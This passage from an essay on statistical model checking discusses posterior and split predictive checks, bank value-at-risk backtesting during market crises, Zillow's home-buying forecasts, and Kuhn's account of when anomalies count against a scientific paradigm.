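| Longest run of errors | 4 | 0.26% | Errors are independent and the rate is constant |

The choice of test quantity therefore determines which assumption the check examines. The model passes if the check uses only the number of errors, but fails if it uses the longest run. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that there is no general rule for choosing, and recommends checks that a model would probably fail if it were wrong about whatever its users most need to know. The number of errors in even-numbered cases would be a poor choice here because its value, six, is unremarkable and probably would be however badly the errors clustered.

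Analysts also have to decide what the simulations should hold fixed. Gelman and colleagues allow simulations to keep some features of the real data, such as the sample size. If every simulation contains exactly ten errors, 0.06% have a run of four or more. The ordinary check gives 0.26% because some of its simulations contain more than ten errors, and those tend to have longer runs.

A failed check on the longest run doesn't identify the cause. One bad record might have caused several errors, which would break the assumption that errors are independent. Or a fault lasting 16 cases might have raised the error rate to about 60% while the errors stayed independent. Telling which happened would require looking at the cases.

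### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check is lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. The check on the number of errors is the clearest example. If the model had made 40 errors instead of ten, the fitted rate would have risen to about 20%, and about half the simulations would still have contained at least 40 errors. At the promised rate of 5%, the chance of 40 or more errors is less than one in a trillion.

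The check on cases 101 to 200 is lenient for the same reason. The model made no errors in the first 100 cases and ten in the next 100, yet 8% of simulations have at least ten errors in the second half. The simulations use an error rate fitted partly to those ten errors. If the analyst fits the rate to the first 100 cases alone and then simulates the next 100, only 0.07% of simulations have ten or more errors.

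Any predictive check combines a distribution to simulate from, a test quantity and a real dataset, as *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) explains. A held-out check changes only the dataset, using new data instead of the data used for fitting. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) points out that the posterior from the first dataset then acts as the prior in a prior predictive check of the second, so this is in effect Box's method with a prior learned from real data.

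Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, get the same benefit by splitting one dataset. They prove that, under mild conditions and with enough data, a correct model fails a check at the 5% level about 5% of the time. Ordinary posterior predictive p-values tend not to fall near 0 or 1, so correct models fail less than 5% of the time and many wrong models pass.

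The result also depends on how the analyst splits the data. A random split of the 200 cases would put about five errors in each half, and the number of errors would look normal again. Splitting by date tests whether the model's past performance predicts its future performance, which is usually what people want to know about a deployed model.

Even a good split can miss some faults, however much data there is. Li and Huggins consider a model that can match the average of normally distributed data but assumes the wrong standard deviation. If the assumed standard deviation is twice the real one, a check on the average has only about a 0.01% chance of rejecting the model at the 5% level. If it is half the real one, the chance is about 33%. To catch such faults, they make many splits and test whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the assumed standard deviation is too large,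 the p-values bunch in the middle, which a single p-value cannot reveal.

Another remedy keeps the ordinary check and recalibrates its p-value, as in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026). The analyst simulates many datasets from the model, runs the whole check on each, and counts how often the p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data. This is easy for a single error rate, but Li and Huggins note that it generally takes too much computing for complicated models.

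Andrew Gelman, one of the main advocates of posterior predictive checks, does not consider their leniency a serious fault. In *Comment* (Gelman, 2007), he rejects the goal of failing true models at a fixed rate, because he assumes the model is wrong and wants to learn how it differs from the data. On this view, the 8% is a probability given the fitted model. That is reasonable for a researcher improving a model, but a team that runs a check every day needs to know how often it will raise a false alarm, and they can't get that rate from the unadjusted p-value.

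Senn (2013), in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, asks how the timing of checks should affect the result. Ordinary Bayesian updating would give the same final estimates whether an analyst checked the model after each 100 cases or once after all 200, but the checks can give sharply different results, such as 0.07% and 8%. Senn also objects that people who keep a simple model because it passed a check, and then treat it as certain, will understate their uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi accepted this point but did not know how much it matters in practice.

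### Misfit that matters

Gelman and Shalizi hold that essentially all models in social science are false, and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them. The same is true of most deployed models. Suppose errors in consecutive cases have a correlation of 0.01, so the chance of an error is 5% overall but 6% just after another error. A test would have an 80% chance of detecting this after about 78,000 cases, or 11 weeks at 1,000 cases a day. But nobody would need to rebuild the model, because the standard deviation of the daily error count would be only 1% larger than if errors were independent, and a three-sigma control chart would give a false alarm about every 336 days instead of every 370.

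The cluster of ten errors has a much larger effect. If the errors were independent, the long-run error rate would be between about 3% and 9%, with 95% probability, given the 200 cases. If errors actually come in batches of ten, the data contain only one bad batch in 20, and the range widens to about 1% to 24%. The observed rate is 5% either way, but in the second case it is weak evidence that the supplier's promise is true.

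For this reason, many users of predictive checks say that the checks assess how useful a model is. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) applies them to an assumption about human choices that experiments had already shown to be false. Another rejection would have added little, so the paper set out to measure the violations. Gelman makes a related distinction in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). In hypothesis testing, researchers usually want to reject the hypothesis, whereas in model checking they like the model and want to find out what is wrong with it.

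A check can also be designed to tolerate small misfits. Gelman and colleagues consider a model with 250 observations and 200 fitted parameters. A standard measure of misfit is 80 instead of the expected 50, which is three standard deviations too high. Their version of the check has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, so the same data give a result only one standard deviation too high. They argue that a misfit of this size may not affect any practical conclusion. Li and Huggins similarly suggest that a single split's difficulty detecting small misfits can be an advantage.

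But when a check misses a misfit because it lacks statistical power, that has no bearing on how much harm the misfit does. The check may pass a small misfit that would injure patients and fail a large one that affects nobody, so it would be better to work out the consequences separately. The small correlation widens the daily scatter by only 1%, while the cluster makes the range of plausible error rates roughly four times as wide.

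Gelman and Shalizi have no rule for deciding when a misfit is large enough to act on. In their 2013 rejoinder to critics, they wrote that they were still struggling with this in their own applied work.

### Rejecting a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi argue that a check can discredit a model even when nobody has a better one, and they loosely compare this with Kuhn's account of normal and revolutionary science. Their main reason is that nobody can list every possible model. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't help much, because that option makes no definite predictions. Box gives the example of three models with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If a fourth model that nobody had thought of is a thousand times as probable as those three together, the third model's probability is actually about 0.1%.

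Some historical cases support this. By 1900 physicists knew of several results that Newtonian physics could not explain, including anomalies in Mercury's orbit. Gelman and Shalizi say it was clear, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed, that something would have to change. They also describe a study of redistricting in US state legislatures. The usual model assumed that redrawing districts shifted the balance between the parties by a constant amount. The researchers didn't try a model in which the effect could vary until a graph showed that the usual one didn't fit. They then found that redistricting mainly reduced bias towards either party.

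Other Bayesians hold that evidence against one model is always evidence for another. Gelman and Shalizi quote a 1995 textbook in which Mark Schervish argues that tests without alternatives have no role in Bayesian statistics. He argues that an analyst willing to consider models outside the current set should add them to the set and calculate their probabilities.

The ten errors show why this view is attractive. If errors are independent with a constant rate, all of the roughly 20 million billion ways to place ten errors among 200 cases are equally probable, including the clustered arrangement. The clustering counts against independence because other explanations make it far more probable. For example, if half of all errors are followed by another error, with the overall rate still 5%, the observed sequence is about 15,000 times as probable as under independence. An analyst who tests the longest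 run of errors, rather than the number of errors in even-numbered cases, probably has some such explanation in mind.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts that checks are needed but wants each one to end with a larger model. In his example, he fitted a straight line to 50 data points that follow a slight curve. A test quantity for curvature gave a p-value of 11.6%, so the line passed. When he added a term for curvature, its 95% interval ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero. He also warns that analysts can keep trying test quantities until they get the result they want. His example is somewhat unfair to predictive checks, since his test quantity used only four of the 50 points, but it shows that passing one check proves little.

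Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a position in between. They compare models by their odds, which doesn't require a complete list of models, and use checks to decide whether the results apply to the real world and to suggest new models. They object that improbable data cannot strictly contradict a statistical model, and that Gelman and Shalizi offer no theory of how improbable data must be to count as a contradiction.

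The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A suspicion such as "something is making errors cluster" is enough to choose a test quantity, but it is too vague for us to calculate its probability. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* notes that the line between criticism and comparison is not sharp, because checking five models and finding fault with four amounts to comparing them.

### A model that has to stay on

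The dispute matters in practice when people cannot switch a model off until they have a replacement. Suppose the 200 cases are hospital scans that the model sorts overnight, 20 a night for ten nights, and the hospital has no staff to sort them by hand. The doctor on duty can correct two errors a night, and any errors beyond that do harm.

If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, about 0.9 errors would go uncorrected in ten nights on average. In fact, all ten errors fell on the eighth night, so eight went uncorrected. The independent-error model failed the check on the longest run, which is a good reason to stop believing the figure of 0.9, even though the hospital has no other model to replace it.

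It is also a good reason to take precautions that don't depend on knowing the cause. If the doctor learns of errors quickly, the hospital could call in a second doctor after any two errors in a row. If errors were independent, this would happen about once every 420 cases, or every three weeks. In this example, the hospital would have made the call after case 142, before eight of the ten errors. Someone who refused to count evidence against the deployed model until a rival existed would have no reason to take this precaution, because a model that is the only candidate always has a probability of 100%.

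Deciding whether to replace the model, by contrast, does require comparing it with an alternative. Suppose the hospital develops a simple sorting rule that has a higher error rate, 8%, but makes its errors independently. About 3.1 errors would then go uncorrected every ten nights. If the deployed model's errors were independent too, it would be the better choice, with 0.9 uncorrected errors over the same period. If its errors come in clusters like the one on the eighth night, the simple rule is better as long as clusters occur more often than about once every 26 nights. One cluster in ten nights is too little evidence to tell whether they do, so the hospital would need to keep counting.

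A failed check gives little help in building a replacement model. In one of Gelman and colleagues' examples, a model of a brain scanner had a misfit of about 30,000, where anything above 23,000 was grounds for rejection. Possible causes included the description of the scanner, the assumption that counts were independent and the division of the image into pixels. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a method that tests a model and, if it fails, lets users switch immediately to a second way of making predictions from the same statistical model. But the method assumes that observations are independent once the model's parameters are known, so it would be unsuitable for the hospital, where that is one of the assumptions in doubt.

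## Bank risk models and a house-price model in extraordinary markets

Banks, like the hospital with its overnight scans, have to keep a model running even when they doubt it. The model estimates how much they could lose on their trading positions, usually as value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, but VaR doesn't specify how much more.

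In backtesting, the bank compares each day's VaR with that day's profit or loss. An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

### Three zones

A bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own model can save money by underestimating its risks. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a standard from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, therefore ties the requirement to the backtest. The bank multiplies its VaR by 3 if it had up to four exceptions in the last 250 days (the green zone). The multiplier rises from 3.4 at five exceptions to 3.85 at nine (the yellow zone), and is 4 at ten or more (the red zone).

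The table gives the Committee's error probabilities for three possible cut-offs. A "97% model" is one whose VaR covers 97% of days instead of 99%.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

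No cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark. Seemingly small differences between the models matter, because if profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a 97% model's VaR is about a fifth too low.

An accurate model has an 11% chance of reaching the yellow zone in any one year, and a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. The zones set no penalty for too few exceptions. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8% of years, but the chance of three such years in a row is about one in 1,900, so a bank with that record is probably overestimating its risk.

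### Possible causes of an exception

The Committee lists seven explanations in four groups, which only partly match the sources of anomalies in the subscription example.

| The Committee's group | Examples | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity of the model | Systems misreport an overseas office's positions; a program divides by 250 instead of 225 | Local fault |
| Accuracy could be improved | The model groups bonds too coarsely by maturity | Local fault, or a paradigm failure if the simplification is basic to the model |
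| Bad luck, or markets moved unexpectedly | Pure chance; higher volatility than expected; assets that usually move separately fall together | Noise or a changed quantity |
| Trading during the day | The bank changed its positions after calculating the VaR | Outside what VaR measures |

The third group includes both bad luck, after which the bank should leave the model alone, and a rise in volatility, after which it should update the model. If returns are normally distributed and volatility doubles while the VaR stays the same, the daily chance of an exception rises from 1% to 12%. If volatility quadruples, the chance rises to 28%. The form of the model could still be right in both cases.

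The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". But it put the burden on a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model is fundamentally sound. The evidence it suggested includes separate backtests for each trading unit, which can trace a problem to one part of the business.

The Committee allowed one departure from the automatic penalty in the red zone. If markets change abruptly, ten exceptions may all have the same cause, which would make them weaker evidence against the model than ten from separate incidents. The supervisor might then simply require the bank to update its model as fast as it can. The Committee meant this only for "the most extraordinary circumstances".

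### Losses of 25 standard deviations

A backtest counts any loss above the VaR as one exception, whether the loss is just above it or ten times that size, although the Committee advised supervisors to worry more about larger losses. A single loss can be large enough to discredit a model.

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated the wait for such a day if losses followed a normal distribution. The middle column of the table gives their results, and the last column gives the waits under a much fatter-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

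| Loss of at least | Normal distribution: once in | Student's t: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |

Bayes' rule lets us use these waits to judge which distribution is right. One 25-standard-deviation day is about 10¹³² times as likely under the fat-tailed distribution as under the normal one. Someone who put the odds at a trillion to one in favour of the normal distribution beforehand should put them at more than 10¹²⁰ to one against it afterwards. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners later called the loss a "10 sigma" event. The book calls the principle Wittgenstein's ruler, because measuring a table with an unreliable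 ruler may reveal more about the ruler than about the table. The number of standard deviations comes from the model, so an absurdly large number is evidence against the model.

Dowd and colleagues anticipated the defence that real losses have fat tails. They called it true but irrelevant, because moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. With the distribution in the table, the decimal point moves 132 places and the loss comes once in 300 years. That does make a practical difference, because a bank could well be unlucky enough to meet such a loss.

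But fat tails don't explain several such days in a row. If days were independent, even the fat-tailed distribution would produce two in succession only about once in 22 million years. The likelier explanation is that the standard deviation was out of date. Many risk models re-estimate it every day. In one common type, known as GARCH, the variance for tomorrow is

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha r_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2$$

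where $r_t$ is today's return, $\sigma_t^2$ today's variance and $\omega$ a constant. Federal Reserve staff estimated $\alpha$ at 0.29 and $\beta$ at 0.59 just before the pandemic crash, according to Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*. With those values, a 25-standard-deviation loss on a previously normal day would make the next day's standard deviation about 13 times as large. A second loss of the same size would then count as only 1.9 standard deviations. To reach 25 again, it would have to be 13 times as large as the first.

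Viniar gave no calculation, and he may have been speaking loosely. If he was right, Goldman was measuring the moves against a calmer period. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, measured one share-trading strategy's three-day loss that month against its volatility in 2006 and got 7 standard deviations. If returns were normally distributed, a loss that large would still be expected only once in 6.4 billion years.

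### The exceptions of March 2020

US banks had 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. The rule covered 32 banks at the time, so accurate models would have produced about 20. The nine largest banks that Abboud and colleagues studied averaged 6.3 exceptions in 62 trading days. If days are independent, an accurate model has about a one in 26,000 chance of six or more exceptions in that time. Chance is therefore not a credible explanation, which leaves faults in the models or a change in the markets.

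US regulators thought the exceptions might reflect unusual markets rather than bad models. They first capped the multipliers at their level from the end of 2019, and later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. Without this relief, capital requirements would have risen by about $3.3 billion. The regulators also granted it because they feared that higher requirements would make banks cut back lending and trading in the middle of a crisis, whether or not the models were good.

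Abboud and colleagues tested whether the models were to blame by running several standard ones on a portfolio split equally among US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation takes the VaR directly from the past year's losses.

| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters fixed in 2019, data a week old | 11 |
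| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 9 |
| Average of the nine large banks | 6.3 |

The banks did about as well as the best of these models, on much more complicated portfolios. This is good evidence that most exceptions did not come from local faults such as a misreported position, but weaker evidence that the models were sound. Even the best model in the table had about ten times the 0.6 exceptions that a 99% model should have in a quarter. Every model in the table also estimates tomorrow's risk from past returns, so comparing them with one another cannot show whether that approach fails in a crisis.

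Abboud and colleagues also argue that the market itself had changed, because their estimate of $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. But the later estimate has a standard error of 0.105, about as large as the rise, so $\alpha$ may hardly have changed.

Their comparison with the financial crisis overstates how unusual March 2020 was, because it sets the worst single day of early 2020 against the 99th percentile of days in 2007 to 2009. For the S&P 500 share index, the falls were 12% and 6%, but seven or eight days in those three years would have been worse than the 6% fall.

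The large banks made money on trading overall that month, because profits on new positions more than covered the losses on old ones. Those profits are not evidence that the banks' VaR models worked, since the models estimate losses on positions a bank already holds. Banks also cannot count on such profits. In the 2008 crisis there was little trading, and they lost heavily.

### Exceptions that predict further exceptions

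If a 99% model is accurate, the chance of an exception is 1% every day, whatever happened the day before. After one exception, the chance of another in the next ten trading days should be just under 10%. If recent exceptions raise that chance, the model leaves out information the bank already has. Google Flu Trends had the same flaw, since its error one week predicted its error the next.

*Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) tested this with data from individual trading desks. Exceptions in the past ten business days predicted further ones, as did the level of the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares. Past exceptions were a better predictor during the crisis than in 2019. Abboud and colleagues had cited an earlier version of this work for its finding that desks' models were slow to take in new information.

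The two studies are compatible. A sudden change in the market can explain the first exceptions in early March, but it is a poor explanation for those that came after a bank had seen several large losses. In the benchmark test, slow updating led to more exceptions. Fixing the GARCH parameters in 2019 added three, and using week-old data added two more.

Faster updating would not have solved the whole problem, since the GARCH model that updated every day still had six exceptions. The regulators could have excused only the first few days, but a strict version of that rule might have penalised a bank that used the best of these benchmark models. Excluding all 16 trading days in the window, by contrast, gave the same relief to banks that updated quickly and banks that didn't.

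The average annual number of exceptions can also conceal clustering. Suppose a conservative VaR has no exceptions for three years, then ten in one month of the fourth, during a crisis. It averages 2.5 a year, as the rule requires, but it overestimates risk in calm markets and underestimates it in the crisis. Abboud and colleagues cite research that found banks' VaR overly conservative both before and after the 2008 crisis.

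### The tariff shock and the current rule

In April 2025 President Trump's announcement of broad tariffs unsettled markets again. US banks had 34 exceptions that quarter, the most since the start of the pandemic. If the rule still covered about 32 banks, accurate models would have produced about 20 exceptions, so the excess was far smaller than in 2020.

In Europe, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each in April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. Deutsche Bank's 250-day count reached four, one short of the Basel Committee's yellow zone. *Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks' VAR models* quotes European bank sources who thought it too early to tell whether regulators needed to intervene.

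The capital multiplier rose to 3.5 for at least one large US bank, JP Morgan, after its third successive cluster of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. The increase adds a sixth to the VaR-based part of its capital requirement. Bankers argued that such exceptions were to be expected in volatile markets, much as regulators had accepted in 2020. People familiar with the bank played down the increase, noting that the rule sets the multiplier automatically from the number of exceptions.

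The exceptions continued in 2026. Goldman Sachs was the worst-affected Wall Street bank in the first quarter (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). In the third quarter, exceptions at US banks more than doubled, and Bank of America and Goldman both received higher capital multipliers (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

A newer Basel standard replaces VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed a chosen percentile. Unlike VaR, this measure depends on how large the extreme losses are. Supervisors still use VaR to backtest the models, because counting exceptions is simple. The standard also requires backtests of each trading desk, and a desk with too many exceptions may have to replace its own model with a more conservative standard formula. Supervisors can waive these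 penalties in a crisis, as they did in 2020.

Some banks avoid the question by not using their own models. The Canadian bank BMO and the Swiss bank UBS chose the standard formula, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). The formula has no backtest, but it can also be wrong. *US FRTB glitch could spit out negative capital charges* (Wilkes, 2026) found that the US version of the new rules recognised too much diversification between the two approaches.

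### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow took a different view of its own forecasting errors. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from owners to renovate and resell within a few months. This business, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow (2021) told investors on 2 November 2021 that it had aimed to stay within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of breaking even. It made 576 basis points in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 500 to 700 in the fourth.

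Zillow did not state a probability of meeting its target. Even if it expected to miss in a third of all quarters, with normally distributed results, a result as extreme as the second quarter's would occur only about once in 190 quarters, and a loss or gain of 600 basis points about once in 270. Within half a year, Zillow had recorded the first and was forecasting the second, so the assumed spread was almost certainly too narrow.

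The earlier error was in Zillow's favour, because homes sold for more than it had expected. A control chart would still have flagged it, since it was nearly as far from the target as the expected loss. Zillow then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Buying so many homes gave little protection because the forecast errors were not independent. If the forecast for a single home were typically off by 10% and the errors were independent, the average over 3,032 homes would be off by only about 0.2%. An average miss of several per cent must come from something that affects most homes at once, such as an unexpected change in national prices. A larger business would have lost more from it.

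When Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business, it reported a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have blamed "Black Swan" events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it would be naive to assume that such events would not happen again. Fortune (2021) quotes him describing the volatility as something Zillow "now must expect in the future" and saying that the business would need too much capital to survive it.

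Zillow had reasons besides forecasting to close its home-buying business. It had a backlog of homes waiting for renovation, and only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it.

How far the forecasts were to blame is also disputed. *Jaeger v Zillow* (2024), a court order in a case that investors brought, sets out their allegation that Zillow's Project Ketchup added "overlays" to the company's pricing to buy homes faster. If an overlay raised an offer by 3%, Zillow would lose 3% on the home even with a perfect forecast. That would be a local fault, which Zillow could fix by dropping the overlays. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, let the investors sue as a group, which doesn't settle whether the allegation is true. Comparing the algorithm's original forecasts with the eventual sale prices would show how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how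 much from the overlays.

Zillow lost about $25,000 on each home before interest, according to The Real Deal (2022), or about 6.5% of the average sale price in the third quarter of 2021. But the worst forecasts did not come true. In February, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had expected. The company may have panicked, but the result also supports Barton's argument, since Zillow had misjudged prices again.

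### Whether a rare event is an excuse

The defence is strongest for a single exception. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three days a year, and VaR sets no limit on how large those losses can be. One enormous loss would therefore be consistent with the 99% figure, though it would discredit an assumption of normally distributed returns. Redesigning the model after every such loss would be tampering.

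The defence also has some merit when a cluster of exceptions comes from one shock. But the capital exists to absorb losses in such conditions, so if supervisors leave out every crisis, they don't test the model when the bank most needs it to work.

The excuse also becomes less credible each time someone uses it. If extraordinary markets came once in 50 years on average, the chance of three or more in the 20 years from 2007 to 2026 would be under 1%, yet August 2007, March 2020 and April 2025 already make three. Anyone could dispute that list, because nobody defined "extraordinary" in advance. Fixing a definition beforehand, based on market prices, would stop banks and regulators from choosing which days to leave out after they have seen the losses.

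The regulators' fear of a lending squeeze in 2020 was a good reason not to raise capital requirements during the crash, but it had no bearing on whether the models were accurate. Regulators could have held the multipliers down and still required slow banks to update their models faster, as the Basel Committee had suggested in 1996 for abrupt market changes.

The excuse was less useful to Zillow, because it could not make up for a bad quarter. It planned to buy 5,000 homes a month. At the third quarter's average price, that is about $5.8 billion of homes a quarter, and a 6% loss on them would be about $350 million. Three quarters at the very top of its target range would only just cover that loss. Zillow therefore needed bad quarters to be rare, and it had too little experience to know whether they were. Two of its roughly 15 quarters, the second and fourth of 2021, were extreme. Even if quarters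 are independent, that record is compatible with anything from one extreme quarter every 15 years to two in every five quarters.

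## Kuhn on when anomalies count against a framework

Zillow's chief executive refused to patch a model he had stopped trusting. Scientists usually do try to patch a theory that makes a bad prediction, and the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that they generally have good reason to.

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is a solved problem that scientists copy when they tackle new ones, along with the assumptions behind it. Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits is an example. Kuhn calls the everyday work of extending a paradigm and making it more precise "normal science". When an observation disagrees with a prediction, scientists doing normal science treat it as a puzzle, meaning a problem they assume the paradigm can solve. If someone fails to solve it, colleagues blame that person and keep the paradigm.

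### From puzzle to crisis

In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn gives the example of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. The perigee moves slowly around the earth, but Newton's calculation gave only half the observed speed, and for sixty years Europe's best mathematicians could not account for the rest. Some people suggested changing the law of gravity, but few took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematicians had applied the law wrongly. We would call an error of this kind in a deployed model a local fault.

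An error of 50% that lasted sixty years therefore turned out not to count against Newton's theory. Kuhn thinks there is probably no general answer to what makes an anomaly worth a concerted effort. He gives no threshold for the number, size or age of anomalies. He holds that every paradigm always faces some anomalies, so merely having them cannot be a reason to reject it. But he lists circumstances that can make an anomaly serious, and says that several usually combine. The last column of the table adds comparable cases from deployed models.

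| What can make an anomaly serious | Kuhn's example | A deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| It challenges an explicit, basic assumption | The problem of ether drag, for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism | Several 25-standard-deviation losses in a row, if the model assumes a normal distribution |
| It gets in the way of an important practical use | Errors in Ptolemy's astronomy, which hindered calendar reform | Zillow's forecast errors, which contributed to a $304 million write-down |
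| Progress elsewhere gives it new importance | The weight that metals gain when roasted, once chemists could collect and weigh gases | The Epic Sepsis Model's missed cases, once researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis |
| It resists solution for a long time | The remaining errors in Ptolemy's system | Google Flu Trends' estimates, too high in 100 of 108 weeks |

If a serious anomaly persists, more of the field's leading scientists start working on it. Their first attempts follow the paradigm's rules closely. Later ones modify the paradigm, each in a different way, until scientists no longer agree on what it is. Kuhn calls this a crisis. In the chapter *Crisis and the Emergence of Scientific Theories*, he gives the example of chemists who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there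 were chemists studying gases. Ptolemy's earth-centred system of astronomy also grew more complicated much faster than it grew more accurate, and correcting an error in one place tended to produce another elsewhere. Similarly, on a small scale, the revision that fixed Flu Trends' underestimates in 2009 led to two winters of overestimates.

A crisis can end in three ways. Normal science may solve the problem after all, scientists may give up and leave it to a later generation, or they may replace the paradigm. Kuhn holds that scientists never reject one paradigm without accepting another, but he accepts that in a crisis they may lose faith in a paradigm long before they can replace it. His position therefore seems compatible with Gelman and Shalizi's view that a failed check can discredit a model that has no rival, since a failed check gives people the same reason for doubt.

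Many philosophers now reject parts of this account. Gelman and Shalizi cite historical case studies in which it is hard to find a sharp break between normal and revolutionary science. Kuhn's list of circumstances does not depend on such breaks.

### Seeing what one expects

An anomaly can become a puzzle only if someone notices it, and Kuhn argues that people's expectations affect what they notice. His best-known evidence, in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, is an experiment from Bruner and Postman's *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). They briefly showed playing cards to people, one at a time, gradually increasing the exposure time, and asked after each showing what the card was. Some were trick cards, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts.

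At short exposures people nearly always took the trick cards for ordinary ones, without hesitation. They might call the black four of hearts a four of spades. At longer exposures they began to hesitate, and some said that the six of spades was black with a red border. Most people eventually saw what was wrong, and after two or three trick cards they had little trouble with the rest. But even at forty times the exposure needed for ordinary cards, more than 10% of the trick cards still went unidentified.

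The experiment may not show as much as Kuhn thought. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung (2011), and records its outcome as mixed. It quotes their conclusion that the findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruities. Kuhn allowed that the experiment might be only a metaphor for scientific discovery, so his historical cases matter more.

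Before 1781, several of Europe's best astronomers had recorded the planet Uranus as a star, according to Cleland and Rimmer's *Ammonia and Phosphine in the Clouds of Venus as Potentially Biological Anomalies* (2022). That year William Herschel, using a more powerful telescope, noticed that it was a disc and that it moved among the stars. He took it for a comet, although it had no tail. Other astronomers then looked again through the telescopes they had used before, and this time they could see that it was not a star. Cleland and Rimmer think the most likely explanation is that astronomers believed there were no planets beyond Saturn. This belief was an auxiliary assumption, meaning that scientists could give it up without giving up the core of Newton's theory, but it still hid the anomaly.

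A standard test can also depend on an expectation. In the 1770s the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier measured the "goodness" of a gas by shaking two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water. Common air left one volume of gas, and every other gas then known left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, Priestley happened to try four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas was left. The usual proportions relied on the assumption that no gas could behave as oxygen does, much as NASA's satellite software relied on the assumption that total ozone would stay above 200 units.

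A computer classifier can make the same mistake if it has to choose from a fixed list. Suppose it is shown a red six of spades, and the prior probability multiplied by the likelihood is one in a million for an ordinary six of spades and one in 100 million for a six of hearts. Both numbers are tiny, but if those were the only options, the classifier would assign a 99% probability to the card being an ordinary six of spades.

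Rachen (2013), in *Bayesian Classification of Astronomical Objects*, avoids this by adding a class for "odd objects" with a fixed weight. If that weight is one in 10,000, the classifier instead assigns a 99% probability to the card being odd. It still cannot distinguish a faulty measurement from a discovery, so a person has to look at each odd object.

But expectations also make anomalies visible. Kuhn points out that the more precise a paradigm is, the smaller the anomalies it can reveal. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory was precise enough for astronomers to worry about a discrepancy of about an eightieth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit.

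### Uranus and Mercury

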